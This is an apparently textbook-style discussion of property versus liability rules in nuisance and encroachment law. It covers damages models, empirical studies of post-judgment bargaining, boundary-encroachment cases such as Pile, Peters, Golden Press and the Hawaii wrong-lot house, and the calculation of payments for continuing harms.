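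Suppose we add to the model a public cost of 10 for each valuation. The factory runs and has to pay damages half the time, so the value of the damages rule falls from 12.5 to 7.5. If a valuation cost 25, the rule would be worth no more than an injunction. Courts can save money by using standard figures, and Kaplow and Shavell suggested that experts could draw up tables of losses, including those that market-based awards often leave out, such as the loss of a view.

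Errors are more serious when they all go in one direction. Courts usually award the fall in a home's market price. Owners who value their homes at less than the market price tend to sell, so those who remain generally value theirs at more. Market-based awards are therefore likely to be too low, and averaging over many homes does not correct the error.

Suppose the average loss in the model is 80, but the court awards the market figure of 50. The factory runs half the time, gaining 75 on average and costing its neighbour 80, so the expected value is minus 2.5. An injunction would yield zero, and correct damages only 2, because the factory's gain would seldom exceed 80. A judge who knows that one side's stake is usually much larger than the other's therefore gains little by awarding damages, and risks a worse result than an injunction would produce.

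Krier and Schwab add that damages may discourage people from learning to bargain. In their example, a landowner has the right to cross a neighbour's land to reach his own plot, then buys a second plot behind the first and wants to use the same path for both. After the purchase, the neighbour can charge him heavily for permission, but he could have negotiated before buying. If courts always let him extend the path for a modest payment, people in his position have little reason to ask first. The argument is plausible, but it applies best to buyers who can plan ahead and has little force for a factory that would have to find every household downwind.

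### Why people may not buy a car by taking it

If damages are so useful, why doesn't the law let people take one another's possessions and pay for them? Friedman notes in *My Response to Bork and Landsburg* that his car, like a house, has more than one kind of protection. Nobody may drive it without his permission, but other drivers may expose it to a risk of collision without asking, and must pay for the dents that are their fault.

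Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law treats accidents and theft differently partly by whether the parties could have bargained beforehand. A driver cannot find his future victims and buy their consent, but a thief knows exactly whose property he wants. They also note that the official value of a thing is only an approximation, so a thief's willingness to pay it does not show that he values the thing more than its owner does.

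Kaplow and Shavell accept property rules for possessions but prefer damages for pollution and accidents, partly because a taker's gain usually rises with the owner's loss. A car in excellent condition is worth more both to its owner and to whoever takes it, whereas a factory does not earn more because its neighbour is especially sensitive to dust.

Damages set at the average value can encourage takings that destroy value. Suppose half of all cars are worth 20 to their owners and half are worth 80, while a taker always values a car at 10 less than its owner does, so no car should change hands. If the court awards 50 for each car, takers will choose the good cars, which are worth 70 to them, and leave the bad ones. Each taking leaves the owner 30 worse off and the taker 20 better off, a net loss of 10.

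The owner would also want to take the car back, since he would pay only 50 for something worth 80 to him. The taker could then take it again. Paying one person not to take the car would be pointless if anyone else could still take it. A neighbour of the cement plant could at least negotiate with a single, known polluter.

### What the owner knows and the court does not

Richard Epstein, in *A Clear View of the Cathedral* (1997), defended property rules more broadly. He thought owners need protection from being forced to give up what they have to anyone who can pay the official price. He also argued that undercompensation is usually a bigger problem than holdouts. *Boomer* gives his argument some support, since the first estimate of the neighbours' losses was about a quarter of what the company eventually paid.

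In *Property and Property Rules*, Smith (2004) uses the cost of information to explain why the law mostly uses property rules, even though most economists who wrote about the subject had come to prefer liability rules.

A plot of land has soil, water, minerals, a view and many possible uses. A rule against entering without permission protects all of them, and no official needs to know what they are or what they are worth. The owner decides how to use the land and gains or loses by that decision. Under a liability rule, someone has to value these things whenever another person takes them.

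Smith thinks the average-harm argument confuses risk with uncertainty. With risk, the probabilities are known. If an asset has a 75 per cent chance of being worth $100 and a 25 per cent chance of being worth $40, a court could reasonably award its expected value of $85. But courts often face uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities or even which future uses to consider, so there is no obvious average to award.

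His example is an owner who buys land because he believes that a rock formation on it will attract tourists in twenty years. Suppose he pays $50,000, the value of the land for grazing, and expects it to be worth $400,000 if he is right. If someone takes the land next year and pays damages, the owner will have to persuade a judge that the tourists will come. The judge has good reason to be sceptical, because any owner could make a similar claim. If the award is $50,000, the taker gets the benefit of the owner's idea, and people will have less reason to look for such opportunities. Under a property rule, the court can wait for market prices to show whether he was right.

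A taker can also profit by finding mistakes in the prices courts set. When a grocer charges the same price for every orange, customers spend time picking out the juicy ones. Smith expects people to search in the same way for property that courts undervalue. Owners would respond with fences, alarms and secrecy, and both sides would spend money competing for existing benefits without creating new ones.

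This is a convincing explanation of why trespass leads to an injunction. It is less convincing for dust, because nuisance law already requires a judge to ask how much the dust interferes with a neighbour's use of his land. The judge therefore has to gather much of the information that a simple boundary would make unnecessary before considering the remedy. Smith still believes that scholars have praised *Boomer* too much and that the presumption in favour of injunctions in nuisance should be stronger than most of them accept.

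### When each side is right

The case for damages is strongest when a harm spreads over many people, the polluter's profit is unrelated to how much any particular victim suffers, and the court has a reasonable, unbiased estimate of the average harm. The case is stronger still if the judge does not know which side has more at stake. These conditions are close to the assumptions of the model, and under them Kaplow and Shavell are right that a rough figure can be better than none.

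Property rules are better when somebody wants a particular thing from a particular owner. Steenberg Homes knew whose field it wanted to cross and had already asked. The Jacques may have valued their refusal more than the company valued a convenient route, but no court could have learned this from the price of farmland. An injunction is also attractive where a factory has only one or two neighbours, unless the parties have already shown that they can't negotiate.

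Two later works shift the emphasis but do not settle the dispute. Hylton (2006), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, finds that Calabresi and Melamed's basic propositions hold up against the newer bargaining models once people's subjective valuations are included. *Who Owns What?* observes that weak rights often help things move to people who value them more, while strong rights often encourage owners to invest. A rule that makes it easy to build a park on someone's land may therefore give the owner less reason to improve the land beforehand.

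A judge should also consider whether a likely mistake in valuing the harm would change what the defendant does. In *Boomer*, the low estimate of $185,000 probably didn't affect the amount of dust, because the plant was worth far more than even the $710,000 that the company eventually paid. If the plant had been worth only $500,000 to its owner, the owner would have kept it open if damages were $185,000 but closed it if they were $710,000.

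## Predicting what people will do after the order

A judge who grants an injunction because the parties can bargain around it is relying on a prediction about how they will behave. Economists and lawyers argued about that prediction for decades, mostly without looking at what litigants did after their cases ended.

### Twenty lawsuits without a deal

In *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?* (1999), Ward Farnsworth asked the lawyers in twenty nuisance cases whether the parties had bargained after judgment. He looked for appealed cases in which the court had clearly given the right to one side and there seemed to be few obstacles to a deal. The parties did not trade the right after judgment in any of the twenty cases, and most never tried.

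The lack of bargaining after judgment would prove little alone, because if each court had given the right to the side that valued it more, there would have been nothing to trade. Farnsworth therefore also asked whether the parties would have bargained if the case had gone the other way. In theory, one of the two outcomes should nearly always leave room for a deal, but the lawyers expected no bargaining under either. Farnsworth later acknowledged in *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)* that this evidence is weak because the lawyers were guessing about something that never happened.

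The lawyers' two main reasons were that the parties were often bitter towards each other and that many did not think of the right as something with a price. Shmueli (2015), in *Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi*, reports that some clients regarded an offer of money as a bribe. Farnsworth compared this to paying noisy people in a cinema to be quiet, which most of the audience would refuse to do because it would concede that the others had a right to make noise.

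These attitudes raise the winner's price and lower the loser's offer. Suppose a neighbour with an injunction would accept dust from a friendly factory owner for $30,000, and stopping the dust would cost the factory $50,000. A deal would give them $20,000 to share. If the neighbour wants an extra $15,000 because he dislikes the owner, and the owner would give up $10,000 to avoid paying this neighbour, the neighbour asks for at least $45,000 and the owner offers at most $40,000.

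Farnsworth argues that courts should usually ignore hatred between the parties and grant an injunction even if that rules out a later deal. He was replying to Eric Posner, who suggested in 2001, roughly, that courts should award damages where the parties hate each other, because they will not bargain to change an injunction. Farnsworth seems to have the better argument, because under Posner's approach a factory owner could improve his chance of being allowed to keep emitting dust by being unpleasant to his neighbour.

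Twenty cases is a small sample. Finding no deals in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. These cases were also far from random, because people still fighting on appeal may be unusually angry or unusually bad at bargaining. Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison made this criticism soon after the study appeared.

Even very hostile parties sometimes bargain after judgment. Shmueli describes Jewish husbands who refuse to give their wives a *get*, the document that ends a marriage in religious law and that the husband must grant of his own free will. In his illustration, a husband demands $185,000, made up of his wife's half of a $270,000 home and $50,000 in cash. The wife sues him in a civil court for the harm his refusal causes. If the court awards her, say, $150,000, she can offer to cancel the debt in return for the *get*. A study by Amihai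 Radzyner found couples making exchanges of this kind.

The difference is probably what the winner still wants. A neighbour with an injunction already has clean air, so a deal can only offer him money for something he went to court to protect. The wife has money but still needs the divorce, which no civil judge can give her. She may have sued mainly to have something to trade, and her husband had already named a price. Hostility alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will bargain.

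### Missed deals without a quarrel

People also fail to bargain when they have no reason to be angry. Farnsworth describes John Donohue's 1989 analysis of an Illinois programme that randomly assigned unemployed workers to two groups. When a worker found a job and kept it for four months, the state paid $500 to the worker in one group and to the employer in the other. People were far more likely to claim the money when it belonged to the worker. On Coase's reasoning, who received the money should not have mattered, because a worker could have offered the $500 to an employer in return for a job, and an employer could have offered it to a worker as a bonus.

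One explanation is that a worker who offers to pay for a job may look like someone nobody wants to hire. Defenders of Coase reasonably call this a transaction cost, but a judge can't observe such costs in advance. The defence therefore makes the theory harder to refute but no more useful for predicting what two people will do.

Robert Ellickson tested another of Coase's examples by interviewing ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, about stray cattle. In some areas the law made a rancher pay for the damage his cattle did, and in others it did not. Coase's argument implies that neighbours would use the local rule as the starting point for bargaining. Instead, they settled most of these problems by a shared idea of how a good neighbour behaves, with little regard to the legal rule. Because these people expected to go on living next to each other, the result is weak evidence of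 how a cement company and the households downwind would behave.

Judges do not appear to count on bargaining either. When Farnsworth informally surveyed 70 of them in his part of the United States, three could state Coase's claim accurately, and none thought it had ever influenced a decision.

### Strangers with playing cards

Bargaining looks much easier in the laboratory. Croson and Johnston (2000), in *Experimental Results on Bargaining Under Alternative Property Rights Regimes*, turned a nuisance dispute into a card game for students at the University of Pennsylvania. One player, as the factory, had an 8 face up on the table. The other, as the resident, drew a 4, a 6 or a 10 and kept it hidden. The resident's card was worth its number in dollars to him and $8 to the factory.

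The factory could offer to buy the card or take it. If the resident refused an offer, all later payoffs halved, and the factory could then take the card or give up and receive 50 cents. Students played 18 games, each against a different opponent, and received the money from one game chosen at random.

The experimenters varied what happened when the factory took the card:

| Rule | What happened after a taking | Factories that took at once | Average offer | Offers accepted |
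| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property rule | Resident kept his card's value, factory got nothing | 10% | $3.80 | 81% |
| Liability rule | Factory paid $6.67, the average value | 1% | $3.96 | 88% |
| Accurate court | Whoever had the higher card won | 83% | – | – |
| Inaccurate court | Dice could give the right to the lower card | 41% | $3.54 | 56% |

Under the liability rule, a factory could take the card, pay $6.67 and keep $1.33 for certain, yet in 164 of 166 games it made an offer instead. Damages gave the factory a threat to use in bargaining and did not replace bargaining, as some economists had expected they would. A resident who refused an offer could expect the factory to take the card in the next round, when the damages would have shrunk to $3.33. An offer of $4 was better than that, even for a resident holding a 10.

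So a high rate of agreement does not show that the rule works well. When a resident who values the card at $10 sells it to a factory that values it at $8, $2 of value is lost. A refusal under the property rule is still worse, leaving the two players with $5.50 between them, but only because the game halves everything after a refusal. With a smaller penalty for delay, the property rule could easily have produced the better result.

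Croson and Johnston concluded that knowing who owns the right may matter more than which remedy protects it. When the owner was known, players nearly always made an offer under either rule. When ownership depended on an error-prone court, 41 per cent took the card without asking, and the residents who did get an offer were much less willing to sell. The uncertain condition fits nuisance law fairly well before judgment, when nobody can be sure whether a judge will find the dust unreasonable. The results also suggest that a clear judgment should make bargaining easier, which is the opposite of what Farnsworth's lawyers described.

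Another experiment, reported in Bar-Gill and Engel's *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (2016), removed the legal right entirely. One player could take a good from another without penalty, but any contract between them was enforced. In theory, enforceable contracts are enough for bargaining to work, because the holder can pay the other player to promise not to take the good. The players' behaviour supported the theory, and calling the taking "stealing" made no detectable difference. However, one contract solved the problem only because there were two players, and it would not if other people could also take the good.

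The same researchers then varied the damages. The owner valued the good at 48 and the taker at 24, and the owner could offer the taker money to leave it alone. Without damages, any payment between 24 and 48 would make both better off. With damages of 18, any payment between 6 and 30 would. The two ranges are equally wide, so a purely selfish pair should agree equally often. The overall results were reassuring for efficiency, but people's ideas of a fair payment shifted with the strength of the owner's protection, in different directions for different people.

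### Owning a right that others can buy without asking

Hardly anyone is attached to a playing card, but attachment may be why real neighbours don't sell. In many experiments, people demand more to give up a mug or a chocolate bar than they would pay to get it. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, though they disagree about its cause.

Jeffrey Rachlinski and Forest Jourden (1998) asked whether the remedy affects how much people value a right they hold. In hypothetical disputes, when an injunction protected the right, holders wanted considerably more to sell it than others would pay to buy it. The gap largely disappeared when holders could only collect damages. Rachlinski and Jourden concluded that people feel something is theirs partly because they can refuse to sell it.

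This would help to explain why Oscar Boomer and his neighbours appealed for an injunction after they had won damages. They may have wanted to be asked for their consent, as well as to have leverage over the cement plant. The finding calls for some caution, since people in a hypothetical dispute lose no money by naming a high price. If the finding is right, an injunction makes the winner less willing to sell, and damages make trade easier partly because the holder owns less.

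### Why litigants and students behave differently

In laboratory experiments, each subject has one opponent, a clear offer to make and a few minutes to make it. The subjects have no shared history and receive their rights by chance. By contrast, the litigants Farnsworth studied had spent years telling a court that the other side was in the wrong.

*Emotional bargaining after litigation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment designed to reproduce some of that hostility by provoking animosity before the subjects negotiated. In one condition, the share of pairs who reached a deal was three percentage points lower. The effect may be small because people set their anger aside when money is at stake, or because no experimenter can make two strangers as angry as neighbours who have been suing each other. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

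Selection could account for much of the remaining gap. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 disputes the parties are willing to bargain. Almost all of those settle early, and only 1 per cent reach a final judgment. In the other 100 the parties refuse to bargain, and 60 per cent reach judgment. The parties would then have refused to bargain in 60 of the 69 judgments. Anyone who interviewed the lawyers from those 69 cases would conclude that neighbours hardly ever bargain, even though the parties in 90 per cent of all disputes were willing to.

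Farnsworth's sample could badly mislead a legislator who wants to know how a rule will affect all neighbours, because she should give more weight to the people who settle. The sample is close to the right one for a judge choosing a remedy, since she decides only the cases that did not settle. However, litigants who give up after trial may be easier to deal with than those who appeal.

When choosing a remedy in a dispute between individual neighbours, a judge should not expect them to correct a mistake about who should have the right by bargaining after judgment. Companies fighting over money may well behave differently, and Farnsworth thinks bargaining could be more common in patent disputes.

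The evidence makes the judge's first decision more important under either remedy, but it does not automatically favour damages. Although damages did better in the earlier model when nobody could bargain, a market-based award is likely to be too low for people who refuse to sell.

### When a payment makes the wrong acceptable

The experiments with cards all rest on the assumption that a payment changes only what an action costs. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found a case where a payment also seemed to change what people thought of the action.

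The researchers studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait when they came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, for arriving ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

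Lateness rose at the centres with the fine and settled at roughly twice its earlier level. It stayed about the same at the other four. The fined centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but over the remaining four weeks their parents were late as often as they had been under the fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made her time something they could buy. Or they may not have known how far the centre would go if they were often late, and inferred from the 10-shekel fine that the worst consequence was mild. The second explanation doesn't depend on guilt, and it also accounts for why the lateness persisted, since parents could not forget what they had learned. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

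The study's limits are easy to miss because the story is so well known. The researchers assigned the fine to whole centres, so they were comparing six centres with four, however many parents each had. They counted how many parents were late, not how many minutes late they were. The fine was also very small compared with a parking ticket, which cost 75 shekels at the time.

The size of the payment probably matters a good deal. A companion paper, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), reports an experiment in which 160 students took a 50-question test. Students averaged 28 correct answers with no payment per question, 23 when they earned a tenth of a shekel per question, and 35 when they earned a full shekel.

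Later evidence is mixed. Holmås and colleagues (2010) found that patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer where hospitals fined local authorities for failing to find them a place in long-term care, although the fines were not randomly assigned. But Ireland's 15-cent charge on plastic shopping bags, introduced in 2002, cut their use by about 90 per cent. Few shoppers had felt guilty about taking a free bag, so the charge had little sense of obligation to displace. A small charge can therefore increase bad behaviour where people were already holding back for other reasons, but the day-care study does not show that charges generally do so.

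Some neighbours do hold back for such reasons. A man who keeps his dog quiet at night out of consideration might stop making the effort if a court charged him $5 for each night of barking. A cement company that already compares the cost of a filter with the cost of a lawsuit is less likely to change its attitude, and its managers would mostly notice how much they had to pay.

The increase in lateness was not necessarily a worse result. A babysitter in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine for coming half an hour late was about the price of the same care elsewhere. If the teachers had received the money and thought it fair, the extra lateness might have left everyone better off. But the fines went to the centres' owners, and the researchers did not measure how much the teachers minded staying.

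## Dealing with buildings that cross the line

An encroachment is a building or other structure that stands partly on a neighbour's land. Encroachment disputes usually have only two parties, who could easily reach a deal if they were willing. But litigants like those in Farnsworth's twenty cases often aren't, so a judge who orders a builder to take down a wall should assume that the wall may actually come down.

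A wall built over the boundary is a trespass because it physically enters the neighbour's land, and it remains one for as long as it stands. Singer (2015), in *House that substantially encroaches on neighboring property is a continuing trespass*, adds that the neighbour may ask for its removal. Courts traditionally ordered removal because damages for past trespass would leave the wall where it was. Letting the builder pay to keep it there would in effect force the neighbour to sell the land.

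### Two foundations and a beach house

In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court case *Pile v. Pedrick* (1895), the defendants followed their architect's advice and tried to build their factory inside their own boundary, so that vibration from the machines would not injure anyone else. But the district surveyor marked the line about an inch and a half off. The wall stood on their land, but the ends of its foundation stones stuck out 1⅜ inches under the neighbours' soil.

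The neighbours did not want damages, and they refused to let the defendants come onto their side to chip off the ends of the stones, even with compensation for the inconvenience. The defendants could therefore comply only by taking down the whole wall and rebuilding it from the factory's side. The judges ordered them to do so within a year, because they had no right to occupy the neighbours' land. In a later case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (1910) explained that the landowner chooses between removal and damages, unless his own conduct would make removal inequitable.

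In *Peters v. Archambault* (1972), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court dealt with a much larger encroachment. In 1946 the owner of a small seaside lot built a house that extended 15 feet 3 inches over the boundary and covered more than nine per cent of the lot next door. The Archambaults bought the house in 1954, apparently without knowing about the encroachment. Their new neighbours discovered it in 1966, a month after moving in, when they had their land surveyed for a retaining wall. The court voted four to one to make the Archambaults remove the encroaching part.

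In Massachusetts, someone who openly occupies land for twenty years can become its owner by adverse possession. The house had stood there for just over twenty years, so the Archambaults might well have already owned the strip if the land had been unregistered. But both lots were on the state's land register, which protects owners against such claims.

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Golden Press, Inc. v. Rylands* (1951) had facts very similar to *Pile*, but the builder won. Its wall, about 160 feet long, stayed inside the line, but the footings ran two to three and a half inches under the neighbours' driveway and iris bed, at a depth of seven to nine feet. As in *Pile*, the neighbours refused to let the builder come onto their land to chip off the excess. The trial judge ordered removal, but the Supreme Court reversed and left the neighbours to claim damages. It calculated that the entire strip,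 from the surface down, would have been worth only about $55.

| Case | What crossed the line | What removal involved | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Pile* (1895) | 1⅜ inches of foundation stone | Rebuilding the factory wall | Remove within a year |
| *Golden Press* (1951) | 2 to 3½ inches of footing | Possibly tearing down the wall | Footings stay, neighbours may claim damages |
| *Peters* (1972) | 15 feet 3 inches of house | Losing a third to a half of the house, on the dissenting judge's estimate | Remove |

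None of the three opinions gives the cost of removal in dollars. The trial judge in *Peters* said only that it would "cost a lot of money". The omission is more surprising in the Colorado case, where the result depended on comparing that cost with the neighbours' loss.

### The relative hardship doctrine

Lawyers call the Colorado approach relative hardship. It is more specific than the general tests for injunctions, and a judge can apply it by asking five questions:

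1. Was the builder innocent? If he deliberately built on someone else's land, the judge may well order removal whatever it costs.
2. Did the neighbour object in time? An owner who knowingly lets the wall go up without complaint may lose the right to have it removed.
3. How great is the disproportion? Removal must cost far more than the encroachment costs the neighbour, and a slight imbalance is not enough.
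4. Does the neighbour lose any real use of the land?
5. Does the payment buy title to the strip, or only an easement to keep the structure there?

A builder who was warned may still have acted in good faith. In *Golden Press*, a relative of the neighbours told the site superintendent, before the concrete was poured, that the building was about eight inches over the line. The superintendent replied that his own surveyor had put it on the line, but he then had his workers move the wooden forms for the concrete. The judges found no reason to doubt his good faith.

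They were stricter with the neighbours, who complained throughout the work but did not sue until the wall was finished. This seems a little harsh, since the two sides' surveyors still disagreed during construction. But an earlier lawsuit would have settled where the boundary was while the footings were still cheap to move.

The Colorado neighbours' only complaint about the use of their land was that a future basement would have to go around the footings. In *Peters*, the house took up a good part of a narrow lot and made it much more crowded.

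The Colorado court did not say what a payment would buy. Chief Justice Tauro, who dissented in *Peters*, thought damages would leave the registered boundary where it was, and that the two owners could then agree to move it. Until they did, the Archambaults would have paid for land they still didn't own. An easement is better for a wall that is likely to stand for decades. It lets the wall stay, and the judge can have the easement end when the wall comes down. If the builder gets title, the neighbour loses the strip permanently, so the price should be higher.

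Massachusetts judges don't always order removal either. They make exceptions when the encroachment is trivial, when the neighbour waits too long, or when the neighbour refuses to allow the work that removal requires. The owners in *Pile* might therefore have lost there. A Harvard Law School commentary describes a 2019 case in which the state's judges let a stairway stay because its owner had relied on an incorrect survey and removal would have cost far more than the harm.

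### The same wall after a mistake and after a warning

Suppose a surveyor misplaces a boundary by two feet, and the side wall of a new block of flats occupies a strip of the neighbour's land worth $2,000. Moving the wall would cost $300,000. The builder relied on the survey, and the neighbour, who grows shrubs on the strip, noticed nothing until the building was finished. Under the relative hardship doctrine, the judge would refuse to order removal and would award the neighbour about $2,000 if the builder receives title to the strip, or somewhat less if the builder receives only an easement.

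Under the Pennsylvania rule, the neighbour would get an order for removal and could ask the builder for anything up to $300,000 not to enforce it. If the two split the difference between $300,000 and the strip's $2,000 value, the neighbour would receive $151,000, about 75 times what the strip is worth. If they failed to agree, the builder would spend $300,000 to return $2,000 worth of land.

Now suppose the neighbour had shown the builder a correct survey when only the foundations existed and moving them would have cost $5,000, but the builder had ignored him and finished the block. The disproportion is the same, but this time the judge should order removal.

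The builder knew whose land it was and could have offered to buy it before he built. An economist might object that the foundations were never worth moving, since that would have cost $5,000 to save land worth $2,000. The threat of removal, however, makes the builder negotiate early, while the price is still between those two figures. The neighbour could not then get more than $5,000, because the builder would move the foundations instead. If the builder expects to pay only $2,000 in damages, he has no reason to ask, and he has a reason to build quickly, because every extra floor makes removal look more disproportionate.

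Universal Hub, a local news site, reports that an appeals court did not believe Driscoll Docanto, a Boston-area builder, had encroached unintentionally, and upheld an order to pull down as much as 13 inches of his building. The courts did not hold the buyer of one unit responsible, because she bought it after construction. The Archambaults also bought after construction, but they had to bear the cost of someone else's mistake.

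### A warehouse on the wrong plot

Sometimes the whole building is on somebody else's land, as in *Somerville v. Jacobs*, which the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals decided in 1969. W. J. Somerville relied on a surveyor's report and built a concrete-block warehouse on what he thought was his Lot 46. It was actually Lot 47, which belonged to William and Marjorie Jacobs. They rarely visited the area and learned of the warehouse only after he had finished it. By then he had sold it, and a Coca-Cola bottling company was renting it for $250 a month.

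The Jacobses claimed the warehouse because under the common law a building belongs to whoever owns the land beneath it. Their lot had been worth $2,000 and was now worth $19,500. The trial judge gave them sixty days to choose between paying Somerville the $17,500 difference and selling him the lot for $2,000. The Supreme Court of Appeals upheld the ruling three to two, reasoning that the Jacobses would otherwise be unjustly enriched.

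The Jacobses would have had to borrow or find $17,500 for an empty building, because Somerville had meanwhile built an identical warehouse on his own lot next door and the tenant had moved there. Rent of $3,000 a year would be a return of about 17 per cent on the $17,500, but they would first have needed a new tenant.

Judge Caplan's dissent argued that the person who made the mistake should bear the hardship. An owner may not be able to afford the building or may have other plans for the land. Caplan would have given the Jacobses the third option of making Somerville remove the warehouse. This would have protected an owner who wanted an empty lot. It would also have helped an owner who wanted to buy the warehouse cheaply, because Somerville might have accepted very little for it to avoid paying for its demolition.

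### The Hawaii house

A recent dispute in Hawaii began with a similar mistake but a less careful builder. Anne Reynolds, who lived in California, had bought an empty one-acre lot for about $22,000 at a tax auction in 2018. The developer Keaau Development Partnership owned the lot next door and hired a contractor to build a house there. *Court orders deconstruction of Big Island house built on wrong lot* (Lee, 2024) reports that the contractor located the plot by counting telephone poles and built on the wrong side of one. The house cost roughly $300,000, and the mistake was discovered when a broker tried to complete its sale.

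The developer offered Reynolds the adjacent lot in exchange. She refused and made a counter-offer. The developer rejected it and sued her, claiming among other things that the house had unjustly enriched her. She had planned to build a home for her children, and according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024), she testified that she was not seeking money.

The opinion in *Somerville* describes a Florida case that would have helped the developer. A man had mistakenly built a house on the lot next to his own, and the judges made the two owners exchange lots, which were worth about the same. But the judges regarded the builder as innocent.

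Judge Robert Kim took a different view of the Hawaii companies, holding that both "intentionally took a big risk" by building without a survey. In June 2024 he ordered the house demolished at the contractor's expense, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Big Island judge orders developer to demolish house on wrong lot* (2024) reports. The building permits were also for the other lot, so the house was illegal where it stood. Kim issued the order as a preliminary injunction, a drastic step because a later trial could not have brought the house back.

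Another judge later chose a firm to do the demolition for $121,690, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Adding the cost of the house would bring the companies' loss to about $420,000. El Cronista's *A woman bought an empty lot in Hawaii for $22,500* says that the developer was putting up about a dozen houses and, according to the contractor's lawyer, did not want to pay for surveyors. Twelve surveys at $1,000 each would have cost $12,000, which would have been worth paying to avoid even a 3 per cent chance of losing $420,000.

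In May 2025 all sides dropped their claims under a confidential agreement. The Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals dismissed one appeal in June, in *Order Approving Stipulation to Dismiss Appeal* (2025), and the other in July. Neither order mentions what happened to the house. The parties had more to trade than most neighbours do after a judgment, because the developer was still claiming over $500,000 and Reynolds over $1.3 million.

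Even the rule in *Somerville* would probably not have helped the developer, because it requires a reasonable mistake. Somerville had at least consulted a surveyor. If the rule had applied, Reynolds would have had to either pay several hundred thousand dollars for a house she didn't want or give up her land.

### The German rule

Section 912 of the German Civil Code sets a fixed rule for buildings that cross a boundary, so judges do not weigh the hardships. The neighbour must tolerate the encroachment if the builder acted without intent or gross negligence, unless the neighbour objected before the building crossed the line or immediately afterwards. In return, whoever owns the encroaching building pays the neighbour a yearly sum for as long as it remains.

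The annual payment is based on the strip's value when the building crossed the line. At 5 per cent, a $2,000 strip would bring the neighbour $100 a year, even if land prices later tripled. Under section 915, the neighbour can instead make the encroacher buy the strip at any time, but only at its original value. The rule is therefore predictable but can become unfair to the neighbour over several decades.

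The timing of the objection matters more in Germany than in Colorado. Under section 912, the neighbours in *Golden Press* might have had no duty to tolerate the footings, because they complained during the work. German courts can still refuse removal on the separate ground that it would be grossly disproportionate. In *Peters*, nobody seems to have objected for twenty years, so under German law the Archambaults could probably have kept their house and paid a small rent, unless building 15 feet over the line counted as gross negligence.

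### Private expropriation or extortion

The main objection to letting an encroachment stay is that it allows one private person to take another's property. The majority in *Peters* worried in a footnote about "private eminent domain", and Caplan made the same complaint in *Somerville*. The dissent in a Massachusetts appeal, *Goulding v. Cook*, repeated the phrase after the majority let a family keep its septic system under a neighbor's yard. The majority assumed that an underground system did the yard's owners no harm, but the dissent pointed out that they could no longer put a swimming pool or a foundation there. In 1996 the state's highest court sided with the yard's owners.

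Judges on the other side reply that a removal order lets the neighbour demand far more than he has lost. The Colorado court said it should not become "a party to extortion". Tauro argued that the buyers in *Peters* had probably seen how close the house was and paid a price that reflected it, and that the order therefore gave them a windfall. The majority answered that the evidence did not show whether the location had affected the price.

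*Kirchner v. Miller*, a New Jersey case that *Somerville* recounts, shows the problem and its limits. A man had built a few inches over the line, on a strip worth $50. His neighbour offered to lease it to him for $60 a year or to sell him the entire property for $2,200. The judges refused to help the builder because he could remove the encroaching part for $75, so he had no reason to pay the neighbour much more than that. The threat of removal gives a neighbour significant bargaining power only when removal is expensive, and courts can identify those cases with the third question in the relative hardship test.

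The owner does lose part of his land at a price he didn't accept, which is the basis of the expropriation objection. But nobody can plan an honest mistake, so the good-faith condition prevents people from using the doctrine to take land they have chosen, as a government can with eminent domain. The condition works only if judges also require reasonable care, because a developer can deliberately skimp on surveys to save money.

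The objection is also much stronger when the owner loses a whole plot. The Colorado neighbours kept their driveway and their irises, and would have gained almost nothing from removal. The Jacobses had to give up their land or buy the warehouse on it, and Caplan was right that they should at least have been able to ask for the lot to be cleared.

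## Setting the payment when the invasion may continue

A judge who refuses to stop an invasion has to put a price on it. For an encroaching wall, the value of the strip of land is an obvious starting point. Dust, noise and shade are harder to price, because they don't take an identifiable piece of land and may stop or get worse. The judge has to decide whether the defendant pays once or repeatedly, and how to calculate the payment.

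### One payment or many

Suppose a factory's dust costs its neighbour $5,000 a year. If the dust will fall for ever and money earns 5 per cent a year, the loss is worth $5,000 ÷ 0.05, or $100,000, today. The judge can award that sum as permanent damages, or award damages only for past harm and let the neighbour sue again as more dust falls.

If the factory closes after ten years, the loss is worth only about $38,600, so a neighbour who received $100,000 at the start has been overpaid by about $61,400. A judge who saw an even chance of closure after ten years could award $69,300, which would be right on average but too high if the factory closed and too low if it stayed open. The interest rate also matters. A permanent loss of $5,000 a year is worth about $167,000 at 3 per cent but only $62,500 at 8 per cent.

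The larger problem with a single payment, which Judge Jasen raised in *Boomer*, is that a factory that has already paid has no reason to stop. Farnsworth's twenty cases suggest that judges shouldn't count on the neighbour and the factory to make a deal afterwards, even when both would gain. For example, if a $60,000 filter would remove all the dust, the neighbour could offer the factory $70,000 of his award to fit it. If there were a hundred neighbours, each would hope that the others paid.

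Repeated lawsuits avoid this problem but cost money. Because of limitation periods, the deadlines for suing, the neighbour must return to court at regular intervals or lose part of his claim. If each lawsuit costs the two sides a total of $20,000 and the neighbour sues every six years, the present value of the legal costs is about $59,000. If he sues every three years, it is about $127,000, which is more than the harm. Actual costs are probably lower, because after the first judgment both sides can predict the next award and settle.

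The limitation period also runs differently depending on whether the judge calls a nuisance permanent or continuing. Suppose the period is three years and the neighbour first sues in the eighth year. If the nuisance is continuing, each day's dust gives him a new claim, so he can recover $15,000 for the last three years and sue again later. If it is permanent, the period usually starts when the harm first becomes apparent, so he may get nothing. A defendant may therefore argue that its own nuisance is permanent.

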